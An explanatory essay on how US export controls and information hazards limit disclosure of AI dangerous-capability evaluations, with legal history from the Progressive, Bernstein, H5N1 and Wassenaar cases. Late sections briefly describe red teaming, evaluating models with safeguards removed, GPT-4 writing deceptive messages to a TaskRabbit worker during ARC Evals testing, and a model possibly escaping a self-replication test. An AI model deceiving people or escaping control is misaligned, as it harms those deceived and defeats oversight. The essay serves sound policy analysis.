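# Export controls and the disclosure of AI safety evaluation details

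## Safety evaluations and the laws that restrict technical information

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The large AI developers run these tests on new models, mostly before release, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be. The two large branches of testing cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

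"Evaluation materials" are what a test uses and produces: questions, answer keys, prompts, transcripts, scores and analysis. Some would be useful to an attacker. Under American export-control law, some may also count as technical information that staff cannot show to a foreign colleague without a licence. So developers tend to publish a conclusion and withhold much of the evidence.

A developer that tests its own model has a financial interest in the model passing, so outsiders have good reason to want to see how the developer reached its result. The central question is how outsiders can check a safety claim when the evidence for it is unsafe or unlawful to share.

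### One evaluation, step by step

Practice differs between companies, but a biological evaluation at a large developer runs roughly like this.

A safety evaluation starts from a threat model, a statement of who might do harm and what the AI would add. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company's report on a 2025 product, gives a short one, defining the "High" danger level as meaningful help to a novice in causing severe biological harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two levels. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of one Anthropic finding, explains that the lower level (CB-1) concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training. The higher level (CB-2) concerns well-resourced teams that would use the model in place of very rare expertise. These definitions are public. A detailed threat model, which breaks the path to a weapon into stages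 and marks where attackers usually get stuck, is more sensitive because it would also help an attacker understand the problem.

The next step is to write the questions and tasks. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) lists the usual kinds: short-answer questions on weapons-related concepts, long multi-stage tasks that the model must complete on its own, engineering problems that substitute harmless organisms for dangerous ones, and extended conversations with an expert who plays the attacker. Some developers add uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without the model's help. The contents page of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, lists two such trials alongside expert red teaming (deliberate attempts by specialists to draw out harmful help) and automated tests for each of the two danger levels.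 This step produces the question set, the answer key and the grading rules. The developer's safety staff and the contractors who help write this material can see it. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights as contractors.

Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools or extra training, which is called elicitation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason in steps. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore poor evidence of safety, and readers can't judge the score without knowing how hard the testers tried. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may also hide an ability that a determined attacker could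 reach, so testers study a version without the safeguards. Few people outside the company see the prompts, the tool set-ups or the specially trained copy of the model that this work sometimes produces. Shevlane and colleagues point out that internal researchers have deeper access to a model than outsiders get through an API, the remote connection that customers use.

Running the test produces transcripts, which record in full what the tester asked and what the model wrote and did. A transcript is mostly harmless when the model fails, but when the model succeeds, it may contain the help that the test was designed to detect. In that case, evaluators also note how easily the safeguards failed. Graders and safety staff read these records, and an outside reviewer may see some of them if the developer agrees.

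Graders turn the transcripts into scores, usually with a human baseline for comparison. The developer then decides what the scores mean, which takes much more judgment than the word "threshold" suggests. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a 2026 notice about its coming model Astra, reports that the company concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the top danger level. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The analysis of the mixed evidence in each case is probably what a sceptic would most like to read, but it stays largely with the staff and executives who make the release decision.

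The public gets the model report, also called a system card or model card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes these reports as a window into how developers test, one that builds public trust and lets third parties review the methods. The developer chooses how much to disclose. A typical report names the tests, gives at least some of the scores and states the conclusion. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1, for instance, names four cyber tests on which the model far outscored another of the company's models. Readers learn from this that the model is strong and which tests showed it, but they would need the material from the earlier steps to judge whether the tests were hard or the graders strict.

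Developers do let some outsiders in before publication. Shevlane and colleagues separate two arrangements: research access, under which outside scientists study a model, and an audit, in which an independent body helps to judge whether the model is safe to deploy. Four organisations come up again and again in this work:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models.
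- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which used to be the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's testing body, and American developers regularly work with it.
- METR is an American nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, the team that tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release in 2023.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association through which the large developers share safety practices, so it is not independent of them.

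### Reasons for keeping a detail back

A gap in a model report can have any of six causes, and it is easy to run them together.

The most familiar risk is the information hazard, which arises when true information spreads to people who could do harm with it. Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described in 2023 how this applies to each product of a test. Results can show that a new offensive technology is possible, which might be enough to start a weapons programme. They cite a remark that no secret of the 1940s was more valuable than the fact that a nuclear bomb could be built. Someone could also train a model on the question sets to make it better at the dangerous subject. Elicitation methods might draw the same abilities out of a similar model, and the researchers advise the most caution with methods that took creativity, expert knowledge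 or long experimentation to find.

An attention hazard arises when publicity points people to a danger they would have overlooked, so even naming a topic can be harmful without any technical detail. The Law Reform Institute, a US legal-policy group, faced this problem when it tested whether models from four leading American developers would produce information that military export rules probably control. Every model did so in at least one category of weaponry. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the institute's account in Just Security, doesn't name the categories tested, to avoid giving anyone a roadmap. That seems reasonable, but it also means that nobody else can repeat the test from the published account.

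Contamination affects a test of school algebra as badly as a test of weapons knowledge. If the questions reach the open internet, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well because it was trained on them. This would make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and better behaved than it is on a test of good behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberately training a model to pass a behaviour test to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and they propose withholding some tests.

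Commercial secrecy is the reason that deserves the most suspicion, because a company with a bad result has as much to gain from silence as one with a trade secret. But there is also a safety argument for it. Scores on dangerous tasks tend to track a model's general ability, so a rival that sees them early may learn that it is falling behind and cut its own safety work to catch up. As a compromise, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other when a model has passed some high threshold, but withhold the finer detail until release.

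A government classifies information when it decides that releasing it would damage national security. Classification becomes relevant to an evaluation when officials who know about real weapons help write or grade the test. From then on, the developer no longer decides alone what to publish.

Unlike classification, which it resembles in a milder form, export law sorts people by nationality and location, and their trustworthiness hardly matters. A British biosecurity professor with a spotless record is a foreign person, while an unvetted American is not.

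These differences matter in practice because each reason leaves a different set of people who could still look at the evidence.

| Reason | Who could still see the detail | What would end the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | People whom the developer trusts not to misuse it | The knowledge becomes common, or defences catch up |
| Attention hazard | People who already work on the danger | The danger becomes widely known |
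| Contamination | Anyone who keeps the test out of training data | The developer retires the test |
| Commercial secrecy | Reviewers under a confidentiality agreement | Often, the model's release |
| Classification | People with a clearance and a need to know | The government declassifies it |
| Export law | US persons, and foreign persons whom a licence or exception covers | Lawful publication, or a change in the rules |

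### The EAR and the ITAR

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, under two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with "dual-use" items that have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced AI chips. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which deal with military items such as fighter jets. Biology falls under both. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the EAR cover proprietary know-how for producing listed pathogens and toxins, while the ITAR cover agents designed or modified for military purposes.

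The EAR's term for controlled knowledge is "technology", defined as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for certain related activities such as repair. The regulatory text is reproduced in *Technology Definitions*, a document from DTSA, a Pentagon office for technology security. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a conversation or something a visitor sees on a tour.

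The ITAR's counterpart is "technical data". Under the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, the term covers information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a "defense article", along with classified information about such articles and software directly related to them. It excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and basic marketing descriptions of what a product is for. Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information, so text written by an AI model can qualify, as Law Reform Institute writers argue in Just Security.

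Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR text in force in August 2026, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If it releases the technology to a foreign person who is in the United States, the rules count this as an export to the person's own country, known as a deemed export. Showing someone a document or discussing its contents is enough to count as a release. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee, so the term includes an engineer on an ordinary work visa.

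The EAR and the ITAR also differ in how they determine which country a release to a foreign person counts as an export to. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, notes that the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR include every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. If a researcher was born in Iran and later became a Canadian, a release to that researcher is an export to Canada under the EAR and to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR.

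Not every deemed export needs a licence, meaning the agency's permission for a particular transfer. Under the EAR, the requirement depends on what the information is, where it is going, who will receive it and for what use, so information can be "subject to the EAR" and need no licence. For some biological technology, the EAR require no licence for transfers to the 43 members of the Australia Group, a group of mostly Western governments that works against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. By contrast, the ITAR require authorisation for nearly every transfer of technical data to a foreign person. Bloomfield and colleagues put the wait for a first licence from either agency at a month or more, though both can issue permissions that last several years. Civil liability is strict, so an honest mistake is still a violation.

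Both regimes exempt information that is already public, a rule known as the publication exclusion. Under the EAR, unclassified technology counts as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example on an open web page. An author may also send a manuscript to a foreign journal editor, provided the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it. The government has made exceptions, such as for files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm frame, which stay under control even after someone posts them online.

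The ITAR version, "public domain", is narrower. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* compares the two texts. The ITAR text lists particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. General release in any other form counts only after the responsible government agency has approved it. Both regimes also exempt fundamental research, the kind whose results scientists ordinarily publish, but the ITAR limit this exemption to accredited American institutions of higher learning, so a company laboratory that might qualify under the EAR can't qualify under the ITAR.

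Under a note to the EAR's research rule, once a researcher or company decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, any technology in them becomes subject to the EAR. Publishing the results removes them from the controls. A company could therefore, in principle, lawfully post on the open web a document that it would need a licence to show privately to one foreign expert. This is sensible for ordinary science because it keeps the government from controlling what journals publish. But developers withhold evaluation materials because they are dangerous, and the rule restricts sharing them privately while allowing the more dangerous step of publishing them.

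BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to BIS guidance (2024), each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how officials will review applications and how to apply. The letter binds only the company or university that receives it, and a breach carries the same civil and criminal penalties as any other violation of the EAR. It can cover items that were not previously controlled. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS sent these letters to chip companies in 2022, before its public rule of 7 October on chip exports to China, and quotes a lawyer who complained that such requirements do not appear on any control list. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department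 used such a letter in June 2026 to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could receive its Mythos and Fable models.

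## Earlier disputes over publishing dangerous research, 1946 to 2017

American export law made sensitive work easier to publish than to share privately long before anyone tested an AI model for weapons knowledge. Virologists ran into this problem in 2012 and computer-security researchers in 2015. Earlier disputes over nuclear weapons and cryptography had led to the main court cases on whether the government can stop private people from publishing technical information at all.

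### Nuclear secrecy and the *Progressive* case

The physicists who did nuclear research were the first to withhold it. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in late 1938, and by February 1939 Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, was asking colleagues to keep related results out of the journals. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the attempt failed that year but succeeded in June 1940, when a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began to review fission papers before publication. The committee sent sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers. Journals were to print them later under the original date so that authors kept credit for their discoveries.

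The withholding seems to have done some good. An unpublished American measurement showed that graphite would work well in nuclear reactors, while German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But the lack of publications also revealed that the research had become secret. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, retells the story of G. N. Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who noticed in early 1942 that the field's leading scientists no longer appeared in American and British journals. He inferred the secrecy and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

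Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information, but legislators couldn't find a workable line between the two, and news of Soviet spying increased support for secrecy. The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Officials call such information "born classified" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if the government had no part in producing it.

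Anyone who wanted to see Restricted Data needed a security clearance. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that private companies could see specified categories of this data if they accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. The law was much less clear about what it required of a company that produced such information by itself. The Commission spent years in the 1960s drafting a rule for this case. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that the Act applied to private work, and a committee of the New York City Bar pointed out that Congress had never clearly considered the question. The Commission gave up on the rule and negotiated contracts with individual companies.

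In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government never alleged that he had seen classified documents. The editors sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors decided to print the article whole, and the government sued.

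On 26 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued. American courts start from a heavy presumption against bans on publishing, known as "prior restraints". Warren knew of no earlier injunction of this kind against a publication.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the information was already public. Morland and his editors held that any diligent reader could find it. The government replied that facts from open sources can become dangerous once someone selects and combines them, and can then be restricted. Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in the open literature, and he gave weight to the skill needed to recognise the relevant facts. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry,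 but he thought the article could save a medium-sized country some time in building one.

He then compared the consequences of a wrong ruling. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe press freedom, which a later court could repair, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning is too broad, because almost any publication about weapons would lose if a judge weighed a delayed article against annihilation without asking how likely the annihilation was.

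Before he signed the order, Warren proposed, as an alternative, a panel of five mediators with security clearances. Two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair would have had ten days to negotiate the specific deletions. People who design outside reviews of AI companies would recognize this arrangement. The two sides did not agree to it.

The information became public less than six months later. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, says in a recording from MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network, that a document containing more of the supposed secrets than Morland's article had been on open library shelves at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, for at least three years. Knoll was a defendant, but he gives the dates on which officials declassified the document and later reclassified it. In August a computer programmer, Charles Hansen,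 put substantially the same information in a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The lawsuit had probably helped the information get out, because amateurs around the country learned from it that there was something to find. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. The Progressive ran the article in November.

The case ended without an appeals court ruling on whether the government may restrain a private person from publishing born-classified information. As part of a settlement in September 1980, Judge Warren released about 95 percent of the sealed court papers but refused to strike his orders from the record. The magazine paid about $250,000 in legal costs.

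### Encryption code as an export

Cryptography had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. In 1978, after clashes with academics who had started to do original work in the field, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), Bobby Inman, indicated to the journal *Science* that he would like one. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, meanwhile relied on existing laws. One allowed the government to order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the NSA had such an order placed on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It backed down when it learned that the material was already in print.

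Export law reached further because it applied to people who had never sought a patent. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society by letter that academics might break the export rules by discussing their research, though a Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own. In February 1980 the Commerce Department used its rules to bar foreign scientists from a computing conference in California, then relented but set conditions on what people could discuss. The House Committee on Government Operations judged that the controls posed "a vague but constant threat to public cryptography", more because of their vagueness than any known prosecutions. It also told the NSA to stop saying, in effect, "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why" to authors who sent in manuscripts.

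Daniel Bernstein brought the best-known challenge. As a student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to post it on the internet. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, he submitted the source code (the program's human-readable text) and papers explaining it to the State Department in June 1992. The department treated the code as a munition under the ITAR, so he needed a licence to post it where foreigners could read it. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint.

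That December President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's ITAR to the Commerce Department's EAR, and Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his suit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the judge struck down the new rules as well in August 1997 but put her order on hold during the appeal, and an appeals panel upheld her decision in May 1999.

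Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the panel's opinion. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, quotes her comparison of source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. She also set conditions for any system that requires permission to publish. The delay must be short and fixed in advance, a court must be able to review a refusal quickly, and the censor must prove that suppression is necessary.

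In September 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999) withdrew the appeals opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, less than five months after it was issued, so that a larger group of the court's judges could rehear the case. The government then changed its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. The withdrawn opinion has no force as precedent, although people still cite *Bernstein* as the case that established code as speech.

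The ruling that survived came from Ohio, where Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export the printed chapter of his textbook, code included, but would need a licence to send it abroad in electronic form if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not hold that the licensing rule was unlawful. It left room for the government to regulate code because of what the code can do when run, and it sent the case back to the lower court to examine the amended rules.

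The January 2000 amendments let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. The lawsuits were one reason for the change. Another, probably at least as important, was that American software companies were tired of losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell strong encryption freely.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Both groups reported laboratory-modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. The results showed that H5N1 might one day cause a pandemic, which scientists had not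 known, but the papers could also help someone make such a virus.

The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the two H5N1 papers. In late 2011 the board advised the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would allow direct misuse. The *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), calls this recommendation unprecedented. The board had no power to enforce its advice. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, NIH, which had paid for both studies, agreed with the advice, and the two journals held the papers back. For several months this worked as well as Warren's injunction or Bernstein's licence, though it was a milder measure.

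The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority now believed that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as hoarding information those countries needed. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's manuscript was "immediately and directly enabling". They also thought the surveillance benefits were overstated, because existing systems were too slow to catch such a virus before it spread.

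Export law limited the board's options in this decision. The plan to redact had assumed that the missing details would still reach the influenza researchers and health officials who needed them, many of whom worked abroad. But the publication exclusion did not cover details withheld from publication. CTV News reported, in *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, that export laws would have made it impossible to share the withheld data, and that one board member said the board would have preferred to keep the redaction plan. The official findings give scientific and diplomatic grounds for the reversal, so it is hard to tell how many votes the legal obstacle changed. Still, it left the board to choose between publishing the details and sharing them with almost no one.

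The board's majority and minority agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to give sensitive results to people with a legitimate need to know. The board warned that many of the difficulties were legal. The government had no such channel ready for these papers, and they no longer needed one once both were published. Officials put their effort into a different policy, issued that same week, under which federally funded laboratories and their funders look for dangerous research before there is a manuscript.

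The Dutch government also decided that sending Fouchier's manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, was an export under European Union rules on dual-use technology and required a licence. Those rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, and the paper appeared in June. Erasmus Medical Center still challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, reading both exemptions narrowly and holding that the work had a practical aim and went beyond what was already public. An appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether the exemptions applied.

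Under the Dutch reading, publication would have freed the paper from control, but the author needed a government's permission to get it published. The EAR avoids this difficulty by allowing authors to send manuscripts to foreign editors.

### Controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, which each member then writes into its own law. In December 2013 the group added tools for breaking into computers to the lists, because European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The new entries defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that evades or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software and the technology for developing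 it, but not the intrusion software itself.

To show a software company that its product has a serious flaw, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it. That explanation may count as technology for developing intrusion software, which the controls cover. The American version of the controls, which BIS proposed in May 2015, would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, and would not be able to discuss a flaw freely with its own engineers in other countries. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest, where researchers win prizes for reporting flaws, because it was difficult to get licences in time.

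Critics also pointed out that a researcher could publish a flaw without a licence but might need one to report it to the foreign company that could fix it. The virologists had faced the same problem. BIS dropped its draft, and the United States returned to the other members to renegotiate the text.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on two exemptions from the technology controls. One covers vulnerability disclosure, defined as reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The other covers exchanging information needed to respond to a cyberattack. The tools for generating and delivering intrusion software stayed on the list, so the controls still covered the spyware trade, their original target. Unlike most export law, both exemptions depend on the recipient's role and the purpose of sharing the information,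 regardless of the recipient's nationality.

### How far the four cases carry over to AI evaluations

| Dispute | Was the information already public? | Was there a trusted channel? | Did researchers get an exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article | In scattered pieces; the two sides disputed the rest | Yes, for people with clearances and approved companies | No |
| Encryption code | Much of it, including in print | Only informal review of manuscripts by the NSA | Yes, from 2000, for publicly available source code |
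| H5N1 papers | The techniques were well known, but the results were new | No | Publication freed the papers in the United States; the Dutch required a licence |
| Intrusion software | The general methods were, but new flaws were not | Yes, between researchers and software companies | Yes, from 2017 |

Controls were relaxed most easily where the information was already circulating and businesses wanted to use it, as with encryption. Evaluation materials are a harder case. A test may draw on public facts, but the transcript of a model that succeeds can select and arrange them as Howard Morland did in his article on the hydrogen bomb. The government's argument in that case, that assembling public facts can itself create a danger, applies fairly well to such a transcript. It is unclear whether a court would accept the argument today, since no appeals court ever reviewed Judge Warren's reasoning.

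The nuclear precedent fits AI evaluations badly in two other ways. First, the government had made the bomb, so its own experts could compare Morland's article with the real design. With an AI model, the developer has the most access to the evidence, and officials have to ask for it or run their own tests. Second, the Atomic Energy Act covers tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, but there is no Restricted Data category for biology or hacking, so a developer has to work out from several overlapping rules what it may share on those subjects.

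*Bernstein* and *Junger* are also a poor guide to disputes over withheld AI evaluations, because both plaintiffs wanted to publish and the First Amendment protects people who want to speak. An AI developer that withholds its evaluation transcripts usually doesn't want to publish them, and nothing in these rulings gives an outside scientist a right to read them. The rulings would matter if a developer decided to publish an evaluation and the government tried to stop it.

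The H5N1 dispute is the closest parallel, because the board sought a way to publish a conclusion and show the dangerous part to a few qualified people. But the board had two manuscripts to read and could question the authors in person. A large evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, and a reviewer may also need access to the model. Health officials wanted the virus data for their own work, which was an argument for wide release, whereas most people who ask for evaluation details want evidence that a safety claim is true. Showing the details to a few trusted reviewers may be enough for that.

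The 2017 exemptions are the most useful model for an AI testing exemption, but they depend on the information having an obvious recipient. A software flaw has an owner who can repair it, and once customers install the repair, knowing about the flaw is much less useful to an attacker. Dangerous biological knowledge has no equivalent owner or repair. The outsiders who most need to see an AI evaluation are often sceptics with no duty to fix anything, and the 2017 wording would not cover them.

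## How developers came to withhold evaluation details, 2023 to early 2025

AI developers used to release some of their safety-testing data for free. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* mentions a set of red-teaming data that was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. The company had hired crowdworkers for that kind of work, and it reported its methods and results. It became more guarded in 2023, when it began hiring biosecurity experts to test models for weapons knowledge. By March 2025 the large developers shared a written position that details of biological tests should stay private unless there is high confidence that releasing them is safe.

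### Four hazards of running and reporting a test

In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues listed four hazards of dangerous-capability evaluations. The most obvious is that the work spreads dangerous abilities through results, question sets and elicitation methods. The models themselves can also spread these abilities, because testers sometimes train a model to be dangerous to study it. Using a standard training method adds little risk. But if the method is new enough to count as research in its own right, Shevlane and colleagues compare it to gain-of-function research in virology, like the work behind the H5N1 papers, and suggest very high security.

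Another hazard is that early results put pressure on competitors. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend (an alignment problem), the developer should promptly tell other developers but describe the model's training only in outline.

They also worry that tests will lead to models that only look safe. This can happen even if nobody trains a model on the test questions, because a developer that keeps discarding models that fail may, over time, select for models whose faults don't show up in the tests.

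The remaining hazard is harm during the test. When ARC Evals tested GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In the extreme case, a model being tested for its ability to copy itself might escape and spread. Secrecy doesn't prevent such accidents, and it might make them more likely if testers can't learn from each other's mistakes.

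Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to share their risk assessments before release so that others could criticise them, to publish results in a form other scientists could build on, and to show policymakers what the models could do.

### What the early evaluations published and withheld

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months of work in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model. Anthropic published its conclusions that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level, though rarely in most of the areas studied, and that larger models did better. The company thought that, without safeguards, the danger could become real within two to three years. It also reported that changing the training and filtering the model's output helped.

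Anthropic had also built quantitative tests, but it left out their scores and did not name the areas where the model did well. It described the details of its findings as "highly sensitive" and briefed governments and other developers privately. It also called for impartial third parties to run such evaluations, with safeguards for the information.

Readers in 2023 could not check the forecast. Its timing has proved fairly accurate, since OpenAI decided in 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent as High for biology, though as a precaution. But this is weak evidence about the quality of Anthropic's tests.

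Six months later, OpenAI disclosed much more about a biological study. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. A random half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone attempted five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

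OpenAI published the statistics, the data and a long list of the study's weaknesses. It withheld the tasks and the scoring rubric as information hazards, apart from one example. Readers still had enough information to question the main finding. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the usual correction for running many tests at once.

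OpenAI kept the number of participants in its experiment low, partly because each run of such a study teaches a new group of people something about biological weapons. With 100 people, the study could detect only very large effects. This effect of caution is easy to overlook because it arises before anyone decides what to publish.

OpenAI admitted only US citizens and permanent residents to the study. It listed this among its precautions against information hazards and did not mention export law, but the restriction excluded nearly the same people the deemed-export rule covers.

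In March 2024 a consortium of academics and consultants tried to write a test that was safe to publish. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that private evaluations kept other scientists from working on the problem. They released about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what is dangerous, such as an earlier step towards it or a component of it.

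Li and colleagues cite export control as a reason for leaving material out, a reason Anthropic and OpenAI had not given in their accounts of biological evaluations. Experts first flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and the consortium removed them immediately. Two more specialists then checked every biology and chemistry question. The consortium then assessed the publication against the EAR and the ITAR with help from outside lawyers. The ITAR review probably mattered more, because posting information openly usually does not exempt it from the ITAR.

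The consortium kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private and used them to check the public set. It tested two fairly small open models on both sets, before and after altering the models to remove hazardous knowledge, and each time the scores on the two sets were close. This is decent evidence that a harmless test can stand in for a dangerous one, at least for multiple-choice biology questions and models of that size, although outsiders cannot check the 122 questions themselves.

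SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose staff helped to write WMDP, chose a middle course for its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Anthropic said in its May 2025 report on the Claude 4 models that the large developers share this test through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic published its models' scores but not the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's score on a July 2026 version, describes the test as excluding explicitly hazardous material, so access is probably restricted in large part to prevent contamination. A shared test lets readers compare developers against the same human baseline, which they can't do when each company writes its own.

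Making a test safer can also make it harder to interpret. SecureBio wrote another set of questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, to assess weapons-related skill without creating much of an information hazard. Anthropic used the questions but could not say what score would be worrying.

Developers had far less choice about withholding details of nuclear weapons evaluations, because of the law on Restricted Data. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The company withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and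 other organisations so they could run their own tests.

In August 2025 Anthropic did publish details of a safeguard, a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and harmless ones. NNSA had supplied a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. The two still couldn't exchange test data, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

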